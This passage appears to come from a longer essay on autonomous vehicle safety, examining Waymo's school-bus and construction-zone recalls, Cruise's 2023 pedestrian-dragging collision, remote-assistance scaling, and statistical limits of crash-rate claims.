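Waymo's cars had often detected the school buses and begun to yield. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and move off. The designers had specified the behaviour wrongly, so better perception would not have helped. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped either, if the specification contained the same mistake.

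In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles after reports that its cars had not stopped for school buses. It had finished updating the software on 17 November. Its chief safety officer said the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five violations after Waymo had told it about a fix.

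In November 2026, the US regulator NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after a repair was supposedly complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate.

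Waymo made its claim too soon for road experience to support it. Austin's 19 cases occurred over about three months, or roughly 1.5 a week. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that would take about 20 school weeks without a violation, but Waymo made its claim within about three weeks of the update. Staged encounters with a bus could have provided evidence sooner, but only if they reproduced whatever made the cars move off.

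Outsiders also seem to have drawn attention to the problem. NHTSA began its original investigation in response to a media report, after an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one incident. Waymo may have already known of some cases, but the public evidence came largely from journalists and schools, much as the nurse had to report the hospital robot's accident with the drip line.

Cruise's driverless service ended in October 2023 because of a collision in which a robotaxi used the wrong fallback for the situation. The robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over with her still underneath. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it assumes that nobody is under the car.

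A fallback can also be safe for one car but unsafe when many cars use it at once. Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* describes clusters of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. With the traffic lights out, the cars followed the standard rule and treated each junction as a four-way stop. One car that waits too long at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens doing so at once can block ambulances.

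Remote assistance has a similar weakness, because it works best for surprises that affect one car at a time. Waymo's cars can request information from a person about a confusing scene while the software keeps driving. If 500 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four people are busy at any moment. If a power cut leads every car to send a request every five minutes, the company needs about 50 people.

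Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely. Its crash figures therefore describe the cars and their remote staff together. They don't show how safe the cars would be alone, which matters for anyone who wants to use similar software where there is no reliable connection.

Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025 and paused it in May 2026 over concerns about construction sites. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into roadworks (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). After the service resumed, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, another reportedly failed to obey a police vehicle that was holding back traffic.

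In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways until the company shows that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too. No car hit anyone in these construction zones, but roadworks are among the most foreseeable road hazards. Waymo had already issued a recall over roadworks, so its checks on the repair seem to have been inadequate again. Its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

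The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes on 19 November, before it had finished the remedy. A separate recall that day concerned police officers directing traffic. One car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, and there was then a collision. Someone has to specify what a car should do when it can no longer see the person directing it.

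It is harder to say whether a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 was a failure. A child ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school, and a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison assumes the human would also have been driving at 17, but a more cautious driver might have been going slower beside parked cars while parents were dropping off children. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are examining the case.

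### How each side reads the record

Supporters of driverless cars see a measured gain in safety that doesn't depend on a full guarantee. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can be safer than human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of state highway safety offices complains that people expect these vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths human drivers cause. Even with the lower benchmark for San Francisco, each million miles that Waymo drives in place of people avoids between one and two injury crashes, a benefit that would be lost by waiting for a proof.

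Sceptics point out that new kinds of failure still appear after hundreds of millions of miles, even in mapped areas with people on call to help. They can add that the record falls far short of the aviation standard. At 30 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 9 million hours, so even with no deaths, the rule of three would support only the claim that the death rate is below about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour.

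Both readings can be right, because the crash rate can fall while new kinds of failure appear. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Some of the new failures, such as those on freeways, also came from expansion, but expansion doesn't explain them all, because school buses and power cuts are part of ordinary city life.

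Supporters of guards can point out that the cars hit nobody in most of these failures. Waymo says its system for detecting and avoiding people was fully working when its cars passed the school buses. The company also reports 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers. This suggests the cars are much better at avoiding objects than at working out what a situation requires. A guard that only prevents collisions would not have stopped them from passing the bus or entering the closed lane. Luck may also have helped prevent injuries. If each of the 25 recorded violations in Austin and Atlanta had a 1% chance of injuring a child, there would still be a 78% chance that none of them did.

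The school-bus rule is a promising case for formal proof, because "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" is easy to write down. Writing a formal rulebook would also have required ranking it above the rule about not holding up buses, which might have exposed the conflict before any car reached a street. The floodwater case is less promising, because a proof would need a reliable estimate of the water's depth.

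The record is evidence both for and against the view that engineers should revise the safety argument while the cars are in service. Waymo found or learned of many faults before they killed anyone, changed its software and, on freeways, withdrew its cars. But it was slow to establish whether its repairs worked, and outsiders can monitor only part of the process. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors.

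### Away from mapped roads

Waymo's record is very weak evidence about less structured places. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that its cars drive only on mapped urban roads, and Waymo says that none of its cities gets appreciable snow. Streets also have a surface built for wheels, other drivers who may brake for a stopped car, and usually a phone signal for reaching remote staff. A forestry machine on a muddy slope may have none of these, and it may be unable to stop safely because the ground under it can give way.

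It would be hard to build a similar record off the road. If a hundred forestry machines each worked 1,000 hours in a year without a serious accident, the rule of three would support only a claim that such accidents happen less than about once every 33,000 hours. The machines' makers would also struggle to find a human accident rate for comparison, because police crash reports and official mileage figures mostly cover public roads. Waymo's cars may have come closest to off-road terrain on the flooded road in San Antonio, which was still on the map but was not safe to drive on.
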